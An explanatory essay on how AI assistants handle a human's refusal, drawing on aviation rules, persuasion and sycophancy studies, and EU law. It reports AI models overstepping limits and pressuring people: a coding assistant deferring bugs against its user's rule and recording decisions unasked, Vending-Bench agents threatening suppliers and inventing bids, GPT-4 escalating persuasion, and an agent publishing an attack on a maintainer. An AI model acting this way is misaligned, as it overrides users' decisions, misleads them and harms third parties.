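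Fear of having to defend a refusal in court could also push a captain to comply, even if the assistant never repeated itself. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* warns of a double bind in which, after an accident, a court could ask pilots either why they failed to recognise bad advice or why they declined to follow advice. A record of what the assistant displayed and why the captain declined would help investigators judge her by what she knew at the time, which is the standard EASA sets in HF-07.

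## What AI assistants and agents do after a refusal

A manufacturer that follows EASA's objectives has to show how its assistant handles a rejected proposal. Office assistants and coding agents are usually released without such a check. Most run on large language models, which can respond to a "no" in more ways than an alarm can.

### New arguments from the same evidence

A language model can word the same recommendation differently every time, so a repeat is harder for a pilot to recognise than a repeated terrain warning, which has only a few recorded phrases. If the captain declines a diversion because the fog is lifting, the next message might stress the passengers' connections, and the one after that the longer runway at the other airport. Each message looks new, although the weather and fuel data haven't changed.

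The model can also fit its argument to the listener. It might emphasize delays to a captain who has mentioned a tight schedule, and safety margins to a more cautious colleague. It can also change its wording from "I suggest" to "I strongly recommend" even though flight conditions are the same.

A convincing argument is weak evidence that a recommendation is right if the model could also have produced one for a wrong recommendation. Suppose it can write a convincing argument for 98% of its correct recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, so a recommendation with a 50% chance of being right before the argument has only about a 52% chance after it. Further arguments from the same data add even less, because they share the data's errors.

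An argument can still contain something useful. If the captain had overlooked the runway length, she should reconsider once the assistant mentions it. She should base her decision on that length, which she can check on a chart, rather than on how well the argument is written.

### When consultants challenged GPT-4

Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied how a model responds when professionals check its work (Walsh, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, MIT Sloan School of Management). Seventy-two Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

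When the consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support its original conclusion. If they pressed further, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. As the questioning continued, the replies used a still wider mix of claims about credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport.

This is escalation, because each round of replies pushed harder for the same conclusion. It is harder to recognise than an alarm that gets louder, because a consultant who reads "You are correct in your assessment" may think the model has changed its recommendation when it has not. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, worries that people will accept an answer because the model has convinced them or worn them down.

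Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that the study used GPT-4, which is dated, and that its task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that defended its choice was not necessarily wrong to do so. He also thinks that models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer. A consultant who asks for a justification invites more arguments. An assistant should probably treat a request for reasons differently from a refusal of its recommendation.

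Accounts of the study also differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article, gives 244 consultants instead of 72. The 72 may be those who challenged the model's answers. The study describes what the model wrote but does not measure how often the consultants gave up a correct view because of it.

People may become more resistant to persuasion by an AI with practice. In *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders*, participants who faced a model were persuaded less as the experiment went on, perhaps because they learned to recognise its style or because the novelty wore off. As with alert fatigue, people who learn to discount a persuasive assistant may also discount it when it is right.

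### Confidence that rises during a debate

People often take a speaker's confidence as a sign of how good the evidence is. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested whether a model's stated confidence is a reliable sign of this when somebody argues back.

The experiment consisted of 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten language models, on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side could win, so the two chances should add up to 100 and the average across all debaters should be 50, however strong the speeches were.

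The average started well above 50 and rose as the debates went on. Prasad and Nguyen repeated the exercise with models debating identical copies of themselves.

| Debate | Average confidence after the opening | Average confidence after the final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical copies, each told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
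| Identical copies, with confidence visible to both sides | 63.5% | 74.2% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished by putting their own chance of winning above 75%. Telling the models that their chance was 50% corrected their initial estimates, but the estimates still rose during the debate.

People also tend to overestimate their chances. Prasad and Nguyen cite earlier research in which college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average. But people's estimates varied much more than the models' did, and the researchers suggest that people adjust more to the situation.

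Debating also differs from giving advice, because the models had to argue for a side they had not chosen, while an assistant that recommends a diversion has no opponent to beat. The ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not describe current ones. The results are still a warning that a model's stated confidence can rise while it receives objections, without any new fact in its favour.

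Arguing with a model can also correct it. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect, and found 577 cases in which the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. But a model often became more confident after changing its answer, and it did not become less confident after defending its old one. A listener can learn little about who is right from confidence that stays high or rises whichever way the argument goes.

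Confident arguments also persuaded both models more easily, although the researchers could not tell whether those arguments were better or the models were responding to the confidence score itself. The opposite danger, then, is that a captain who wants to correct an assistant might succeed by sounding certain.

### Giving in too easily

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Developers train many assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) traces the problem to this kind of training, according to an O'Reilly article. Prasad and Nguyen also cite research in which persuasive dialogue led models to abandon correct beliefs.

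A sycophantic assistant is unsafe to rely on, even though it is pleasant to refuse. Suppose an assistant correctly warns a captain that her aircraft will arrive with too little fuel. She replies that this seems unlikely, and the assistant apologises and withdraws the warning, although she has given it no evidence. She may now be more confident than if it had never warned her, because it appears to have checked and agreed with her.

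To calculate the damage, suppose half of an assistant's warnings are correct and the user objects to each one without giving a reason.

| Type of assistant | Keeps a correct warning | Keeps a wrong warning | Chance the warning is correct if kept | Chance it is correct if withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 100% | 100% | 50% | (never withdrawn) |
| Usually gives way | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
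| Rechecks its evidence | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A stubborn assistant and a sycophantic one share a fault, since each reacts to an objection the same way whether or not its warning is correct. The user has reason to take an assistant's second answer seriously only if the assistant went back to the data.

A fair test therefore has to include both users who are right and users who are wrong. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) examines both robustness (keeping a correct answer) and adaptability (accepting a valid correction). A developer who measured only how often a model gave in could improve the score by making the model reject valid corrections too.

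Giving way in words and giving way in action can also come apart, as happened to a developer whose assistant kept agreeing with him.

### A coding assistant that kept proposing a delay

The developer maintains an open-source tool for finding bugs. He used Claude Cowork, an assistant from Anthropic, to plan the work and send instructions to a second AI agent. In the article published by O'Reilly, he says he had no deadline and had told the assistant to include every outstanding fix in the current release. Claude Cowork kept proposing to leave some of them for a later release that he had not planned.

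He had the assistant search about six weeks of his chats for such proposals. It found more than a dozen, five of which directly contradicted his rule while the rule was in the conversation. The assistant was counting its own proposals, so the number may not be exact, but the quoted messages are hard to explain away. One of them repeated his rule accurately and still listed items as "acceptable to defer".

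The assistant kept making the same proposal in different words. It once wrote of items to "carry forward". When the user asked what that meant, it replied that it had been inventing a future release to hold deferred work. Within a day it had deferred 11 of the 15 findings from a code review. The next morning it proposed a release with seven known bugs and cited the user's own rule in support.

The assistant mostly repeated itself, but it escalated when it asked whether he wanted two bugs fixed now and, in the same message, recorded both as deferred. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the assistant had moved from suggesting an action to acting and then informing him. The harm was small because the action stayed inside his project and he noticed it, but a busier person might have found out only when the bugs reached users.

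When he objected, the assistant admitted that it had fallen back into the same pattern. A user can't tell from such a reply whether a refusal has taken effect. The assistant's behavior over the following days is better evidence.

The cause is less clear. The assistant said it had felt pressure to finish quickly, but the developer treats this explanation as a guess, citing research showing that a model's account of its reasons can leave out what influenced its answer. The second agent had a separate memory and made the same kind of proposal, which suggests that the length of one conversation was not the whole cause. But it took its instructions from the first agent, so it may have picked up the idea there.

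### A dispute with a simulated supplier

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine business to run. In each of its five runs, a model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and ordered stock by email from suppliers whose replies another model wrote.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money without sending the goods. Haiku had checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived.

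It then emailed the supplier every day. The first emails gave 30 days' notice of legal action, and the notice period shrank until one email gave one second. That email demanded $30,926.50, made up of a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of fees, and $30,500 for the destruction of the business. By day 124 it calculated the damages at $54,520.50.

The emails were both repetitive and escalating. Each could report one more day and another $2 in fees, but all of them rested on the same stock check, and a second check would have ended the dispute. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it treated falling fuel as a new reason to propose a diversion.

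Haiku also tried to take the matter beyond the supplier by telling a helper agent to prepare a court claim and a press release. The helper could do neither, because it could only do things like stock the machine, set its prices and collect the cash. That limit would have contained threats in a real business, though the designers had not put it there for that purpose.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made a related mistake in its shortest run. It assumed that an order had arrived early, could not stock the machine, declared the business closed, and wrote to the FBI's cybercrime unit to report the $2 fee as theft. Sonnet escalated this way even though it had the best average result of all the models, $2,217.93, compared with $844.05 for the one person who tried the task.

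Most of the failures Backlund and Petersson examined began with a wrong assumption about a delivery, which the model did not check. They found little evidence that forgetting was the cause, even though the models kept only their most recent history in view. Haiku stopped making sales after 8 days on average, but its memory did not fill up until day 32.

Newer models behave differently in the simulation, though not necessarily better. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version, but also made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A made-up bid may do more harm in a negotiation than a one-second deadline, because the other side may mistake it for new evidence.

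### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people operate AI agents on their own computers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published on The Shamblog.

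The maintainer's reasons for refusing did not depend on the quality of the code. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and it had set this task aside for beginners to learn from, as he explains in his next post (reproduced in AI Incident Database, 2026). The agent commented that he should "judge the code, not the coder", which disputed the policy but gave him no new information. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding anyway.

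The agent repeated itself very little before escalating. It went almost directly from the refusal to attacking the person who had refused, in front of people who had no part in the decision. By Shambaugh's estimate, about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its post but not the full discussion. The agent later published an apology but left the original post up.

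It is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. The Shamblog's record of its activity shows it working regularly, day and night, over 59 hours, with the attack about 8 hours in. An anonymous person claiming to be the operator wrote that they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, but nobody has verified their account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. Willison (2026) thought the behaviour plausible for such an agent but noted that a person could easily have prompted it.

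The operator's account also includes the agent's instruction file, which told it "Don't stand down" when it was right and not to let people intimidate it. When the agent reported comments from others, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. If the account is true, this habit removed the chance for a person to stop the post. An instruction to persist may be harmless in a chat, where the worst result is a tedious argument, but much riskier for an agent that can publish.

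Set side by side, the three cases differ most in how far the disagreement spread.

| Case | Repetition | Escalation | Action outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | The same deferral in new words, over about six weeks | It recorded a decision before the developer answered | Only in the project's own records |
| Simulated supplier | Daily emails about one delivery | Shorter deadlines, larger demands and threats | Attempted, but the helper agent lacked the tools |
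| Software maintainer | Hardly any | A personal attack after the refusal | A public blog post about a real person |

None of these accounts gives a rate. People write about assistants that behave strangely, not about the many times an agent accepted a refusal and went on with its work.

### Written rules and whether models follow them

OpenAI sets out how its models should handle disagreement in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version warned against an assistant that agrees to everything. It allowed the assistant to "politely push back" when a request conflicts with established principles or with the user's best interests.

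This addresses sycophancy, and "politely" at least excludes threats. But permission to object does not specify how often an assistant may object to the same decision. EASA's objective on rejected proposals similarly leaves designers to work out what "act upon" means. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a section on balancing the user's autonomy with precautions against harm, but that section explains when a model should refuse a request, not what it should do after a user refuses its advice.

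Users can write narrower rules themselves. The developer with the insistent coding assistant first required a safety pause in scripts that could destroy data, but this did not change the wider pattern. He then banned closing questions such as "want me to...?" He replaced the ban within a day because he expected the assistant to keep pushing with different wording, as it had when it adopted "carry forward". Under his next rule, the assistant should end a finished response by reporting that the work is done, without proposing further steps, announcing future work or leaving a task waiting for his approval.

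After hundreds of exchanges, the pattern had not returned at the ends of responses when he wrote the article. He is cautious about this result because he had also become quicker to notice the behaviour and steer around it, and he had already seen the same pressure appear somewhere the rule didn't cover.

A controlled test offers some support for his approach. The O'Reilly article cites *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), which gave agents 200 programming tasks where the right choice was to change nothing. The agents made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks. They chose inaction only if their instructions explicitly presented it as a way to succeed. No user had refused anything in these tasks, but an agent that doesn't treat inaction as a good result will probably have trouble carrying out a refusal.

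A direct test would have a user decline a recommendation for a stated reason and then continue with related work. The facts would stay the same for, say, the next 20 messages, while researchers counted how often the assistant raised the recommendation again, including in different words. They would then introduce a fact that undermined the user's reason and see whether the assistant spoke up. They would also have to inspect the assistant's files and outgoing messages, because the coding assistant would have looked obedient from its replies alone.

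Written rules are least reliable when breaking them would do the most harm. The coding assistant could quote the rule it was breaking, so an agent told never to attack people online might do it anyway. Requiring a person to read and approve everything an agent writes before it is published does not depend on the agent following its instructions.

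## User autonomy and the right to the last word

When an AI agent needs approval before it publishes anything, a person has the last word. That is easy to accept for a blog post, but harder when the person's decision could kill somebody else. How often a system may ask again depends partly on whose decision it is and who would be harmed if it turns out badly.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Autonomy can mean a person's control over their own life. Suppose a woman reads a phone app's reminder to get a flu vaccination and declines. The decision concerns her own body and most of the risk is hers, so she owes the app no reason. The app could fairly ask again next autumn, or if her doctor records a new illness, but not every morning. Her choice is not entirely private, though, because flu spreads to other people.

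People also use "autonomy" for a professional's authority over a task. The US regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft's operation and gives the pilot final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the operating rules as far as necessary. If the FAA asks for a written report afterwards, the pilot must send one.

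The rule does not restrict what an assistant may say. A captain can hear a recommendation twice and still have final authority, so the case for repeating it depends on whether that helps her do her job. Unlike the woman with the vaccination reminder, she cannot refuse on a whim, because she has to answer for the result.

A plant operator has professional authority too, but in a control room the duty to other people matters more. If the operator ignores a rising level in a drum, the workers outside face most of the danger, and the operator can't accept that risk for them. So the system has a stronger reason to ask again, and a reason to tell a supervisor.

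An airline captain is in much the same position. Another US rule, 14 CFR 121.533 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), gives her full authority over the crew and makes her responsible for the safety of everyone on board. She has the last word because somebody must decide quickly for the passengers' benefit, not because the flight concerns only her.

Feeling in control is a poor measure of user autonomy. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 people who used chatbots daily. Many felt more capable, and serious mistakes by the chatbot often did not put them off. Yet one man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum, and worried that he was losing his mental agility. The researchers caution that feeling more capable may not bring lasting ability. They did not study repeated prompts,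 but designers should probably check what happens when people refuse, as well as asking whether they feel in control.

### Why an informed refusal should stand

A refusal is informed if the person has understood the recommendation, the main reasons for it and the likely consequences of declining. Such a person has already weighed this information, so repeating the message only makes her decide again.

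Repetition can also bias the result, because a system that asks again after a "no" usually stops after a "yes". Suppose a captain has a 5% chance of giving in to each repeat, and that each chance is independent. After 20 repeats, the probability that she has agreed at least once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

although nothing about the flight has changed. Her eventual agreement would be poor evidence of what she thinks best.

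On this view, a refusal lasts until the facts change in a way that bears on her reason for refusing. If she declined because the fog was lifting, a report that it has thickened is relevant, but a slightly shorter route to the other airport probably isn't.

The argument is weaker when the system cannot tell whether the refusal was informed. Someone who taps "decline" half a second after a message appears has probably not read it. In that case, one follow-up that states the most important fact is reasonable, because it gives the person a first real chance to consider the advice.

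### Impaired judgement and danger to others

A captain who is short of oxygen may calmly refuse to descend. Lack of oxygen dulls judgement and can leave a person feeling well, so accepting her refusal would not mean respecting a considered choice. Even a clear-headed captain cannot consent to a risk of death on her passengers' behalf.

This objection shows that a refusal does not always settle the matter, but it mostly supports measures other than repetition. Repeating a message to an impaired captain relies on the person least able to respond. If the captain may be short of oxygen, the assistant can instead check the cabin pressure and alert the other pilot. If the passengers are in danger, a second person with authority over the flight can examine the evidence.

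Disagreement alone is weak evidence of impairment. Suppose that 1 captain in 1,000 is impaired, that impaired captains refuse half of all recommendations, and that the rest refuse 20%. A refusal raises the probability of impairment from 0.1% to about 0.25%. A system that treated every refusal as a symptom would misjudge about 399 of every 400 captains who refused. A system needs separate evidence of impairment, such as low cabin pressure or a failure to answer simple questions.

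Even when a decision puts others in danger, the human may be right. The passengers would also suffer if a mistaken assistant talked the captain out of a safe landing. They need the better decision, which is sometimes the captain's.

### An illustrative test for asking again

A simple calculation can bring some of these considerations together. The test below is an illustration made up for this discussion, not an established standard. A system may prompt again if

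p × r × L > c.

Here p is the chance that the person is wrong, and r is the chance that the prompt changes the action. L is the loss avoided if the action changes, and c is the loss the prompt causes, including a weaker response to later alerts. L and c must be in the same units.

| Prompt | p | r | L | p × r × L | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recommendation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 30 | 5 | Passes |
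| Repeat without new evidence | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 2 | 5 | Fails |
| Second prompt with new evidence | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 120 | 5 | Passes |

The repeat fails because it would hardly ever change what the captain does, even though she is as likely to be wrong as before and the loss is just as large. By the same formula, the smallest p that justifies a prompt is c / (r × L), which is about 1.7% for the first recommendation and 25% for the bare repeat. New evidence helps by making it more likely that she is wrong and by giving her a reason to reconsider.

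The same test gives different results in the three settings. The woman who declined a vaccination is entitled to decide how much avoiding the illness is worth to her, so the app should not set L itself. In a refinery L may be very large, but during an alarm flood r is low and c is high, because each extra message can hide another. A call to a supervisor may have a much higher r than a tenth alarm on the same screen.

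The test leaves out the harm done when a person who was right gives in. Suppose that the captain is right 90% of the time, that the first recommendation talks her out of a correct decision in 5% of those cases, and that each such mistake also costs 1,000. The expected harm is

0.9 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 45,

which is more than the benefit of 30. The first prompt would then do more harm than good. The experiments in which assistants argued people out of correct answers suggest that this omission is not a minor one.

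If the assistant itself estimates p, the chance that the captain is mistaken, then misreading the weather will lead it both to recommend the wrong airport and to overestimate p. Its designers would do better to set p from past results, such as how often captains who refused similar advice turned out to be wrong.

With a very large L, the test can permit almost endless prompting. If L is 1,000,000, a repeat passes even when only 1 in 10,000 repeats changes what the captain does. Raising c with every repeat would help, since each one makes the captain less likely to notice the next alert. But the calculation would still leave out the right to be left alone, which is the main basis for objecting to a daily vaccination reminder, so a limit on the number of prompts has to come from outside it.

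### When may a machine take over?

If a prompt rarely changes what people do, a designer may be tempted to let the machine act instead. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) analysed this choice for cars in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. They questioned the principle that a human must always have final authority, because people can misread a situation or react too late.

In one of their examples, the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does not respond. The computer has to detect the danger and notice that the driver is not braking. It can then sound a warning or apply the brakes. If its two judgements fail independently, the probability that a warning prevents the accident is

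P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds to the warning).

Automatic braking removes the last factor, which has much the same role as r in the test above. It therefore prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does, and more whenever some drivers fail to respond.

The computer can also mistakenly detect danger. It does so equally often whether it warns or brakes, but the consequences differ. A needless warning annoys the driver and may make them distrust the system, while needless emergency braking may cause the car behind to hit theirs. The computer could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more information, but this suits automatic braking better than warnings, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to react.

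Inagaki and Sheridan give formulas without numbers, and the formulas do not include how often danger occurs. Suppose a computer makes 100,000 checks while drivers are not braking, and 10 of these involve real danger. Suppose also that the computer detects real danger 95% of the time and a driver's inaction 99% of the time, that it wrongly detects danger in 0.1% of safe checks, and that drivers respond to 70% of warnings.

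| Type of support | Accidents prevented, out of 10 | False interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 6.6 | 99 warnings |
| Automatic braking | 9.4 | 99 emergency stops |

Automatic braking prevents nearly three more accidents, but it causes 99 needless stops instead of 99 needless warnings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the stops are. The formulas show that acting is more effective than warning when the danger is real, but not that it is better overall.

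In the other example, a driver is about to change lanes and has not noticed a faster car coming up from behind. The computer infers the driver's intention from signs such as glances in the side mirror. It can warn the driver, block the steering for a moment ("hard protection"), or stiffen the wheel so that the driver can still turn it, but only with more force ("soft protection"). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it also blocks lane changes that would have been safe.

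In a simulator study by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept a computer that blocked their lane changes, even though it never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but be reluctant to let it forbid what they want to do. They propose soft protection as one solution, because the driver can take back authority.

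The declined diversion is more like the lane change than the missed braking, because the captain wants to continue and the machine would be stopping her. But she may have half an hour to consider the evidence, whereas a driver has seconds. The paper's case for machine authority is strongest when there is too little time for a warning to work, so it does little to justify an assistant changing an aircraft's destination after the captain has refused.

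### Repeated requests under EU law

Outside safety work, designers often repeat requests because a "yes" benefits the company. An app may keep asking for permission to send notifications until the user gives in. Critics of manipulative design, or "dark patterns", call this nagging. Because the company needs only one "yes", nagging exploits the same bias as the captain's 20 prompts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024, covers some of these practices. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the European Commission may issue guidelines on how this applies to particular practices, including repeatedly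 asking users to make a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups that interfere with their experience.

Article 25 lists repeated requests as a subject for guidelines but does not ban all of them. Recital 67, part of the preamble that explains the Act's purpose, however, states that the prohibition should include them. A court could use the recital to interpret the article, but would still have to decide whether a particular series of prompts materially impaired users' decisions.

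DSA Observatory's *Investigation* describes how Snapchat sent users a pop-up every few days asking them to allow notifications they had turned off. The article claims that the Act "specifically prohibits" this, which is stronger than Article 25's wording, but the pop-up closely fits the practice Article 25 describes. The user has already made a choice, and nothing suggests that the facts behind that choice change every few days.

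The prohibition also has a large exception for practices covered by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices or its data protection regulation. Data protection law may therefore apply instead when a platform keeps asking for consent to use personal data. In a thesis, Jakubek (2026) examines the sources of legal uncertainty in this area, where several consumer laws apply alongside the Digital Services Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, nevertheless relies on the Act, quoting Recital 67 in a complaint against YouTube, but the complaint itself does not establish that YouTube broke the law.

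Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms, so it does not protect a captain using a cockpit assistant. It is still a useful model for designers because it treats a choice already made as a reason not to ask again. Designers would need to add an exception for new safety information, which an app requesting permission to send notifications rarely has.

### The right to override an AI

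Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. This requirement was originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready. How and when it applies now depends on the type of system.

| High-risk AI system | How the oversight requirement applies | Date |
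|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Directly, though the Commission may limit requirements that duplicate other EU law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through new requirements in the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Civil aviation | The Commission must take the requirement into account when it writes aviation rules | No fixed date for those rules |

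Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An assistant sold in 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without meeting Article 14.

Some assistants may fall outside the high-risk rules. AI in a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or that its failure would endanger people or property. The provider determines the intended purpose, and according to the European Union, functions solely for user assistance or better performance do not count as safety functions. A supplier might therefore present an alarm adviser as an efficiency tool, but it would still have to consider what happens if the adviser fails, for example by hiding a critical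 alarm.

The right to override an output is also narrower than a right to the last word. A system could let people reject every recommendation and still repeat it a minute later. MCAS likewise let pilots reverse each movement of the stabiliser and then moved it again. A refusal has to last for some time to be useful, and the manufacturer or a more detailed rule would have to specify how long.

### Blame for following and for refusing

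A right to refuse is worth less if people expect to be blamed for using it. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a double bind in which a captain may have to defend herself in court after an accident whether she followed the AI's advice or rejected it.

Aviation has tried to limit blame through a principle called just culture. Pilots and controllers report their mistakes so that others can learn from them, and are generally not punished unless they were reckless or meant to do harm. European law on incident reporting includes this principle. AI makes it harder to apply. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI, and a case against its developers would be legally complex. Judges and juries may also struggle to understand how the AI reached its advice, and knowing the outcome can make the right decision look more obvious than it was. The captain may then be the easiest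 person to hold responsible.

According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, this risk could lead unions to reject AI assistants. The paper recommends trying out hypothetical cases in advance, in "legal sandboxes", to see what lawyers would argue and how the cases might end.

A log of the warnings is likely to add pressure to comply. Suppose an assistant recommends that a captain divert a flight, then repeats the recommendation five times without new evidence. If she refuses each time and an accident follows, a lawyer could present the six logged warnings as six missed chances, although she had only one set of facts to judge. A captain who expects this has a reason to divert that is unrelated to the flight's safety. If she diverts and something goes wrong, she can point to the recommendation.

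Court cases are a misleading sample of the times captains refuse an AI assistant's advice. If captains are right in 90% of refusals, 900 of every 1,000 refusals are good decisions. Those flights mostly end without incident, so nobody has a reason to read their logs. Investigators mainly see the refusals that went wrong, and may conclude that captains should nearly always obey the assistant.

Keeping no log would be worse. The Lion Air crew took over an aircraft whose previous override nobody had recorded. A fairer log would group identical prompts as one warning, mark any new evidence, and let the captain add her reason during the flight or after landing. Airlines could also review a sample of uneventful flights to learn how often refusals were right and to estimate p better.

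Data on a pilot's heart rate and other signs of their condition needs stricter protection. An assistant might use it to detect impairment, but pilots may fear that it will cast doubt on their medical fitness to fly. If an airline could use the data against them, many would probably object to the sensors, and the assistant would have less evidence for judging whether a refusal came from impairment or careful thought.
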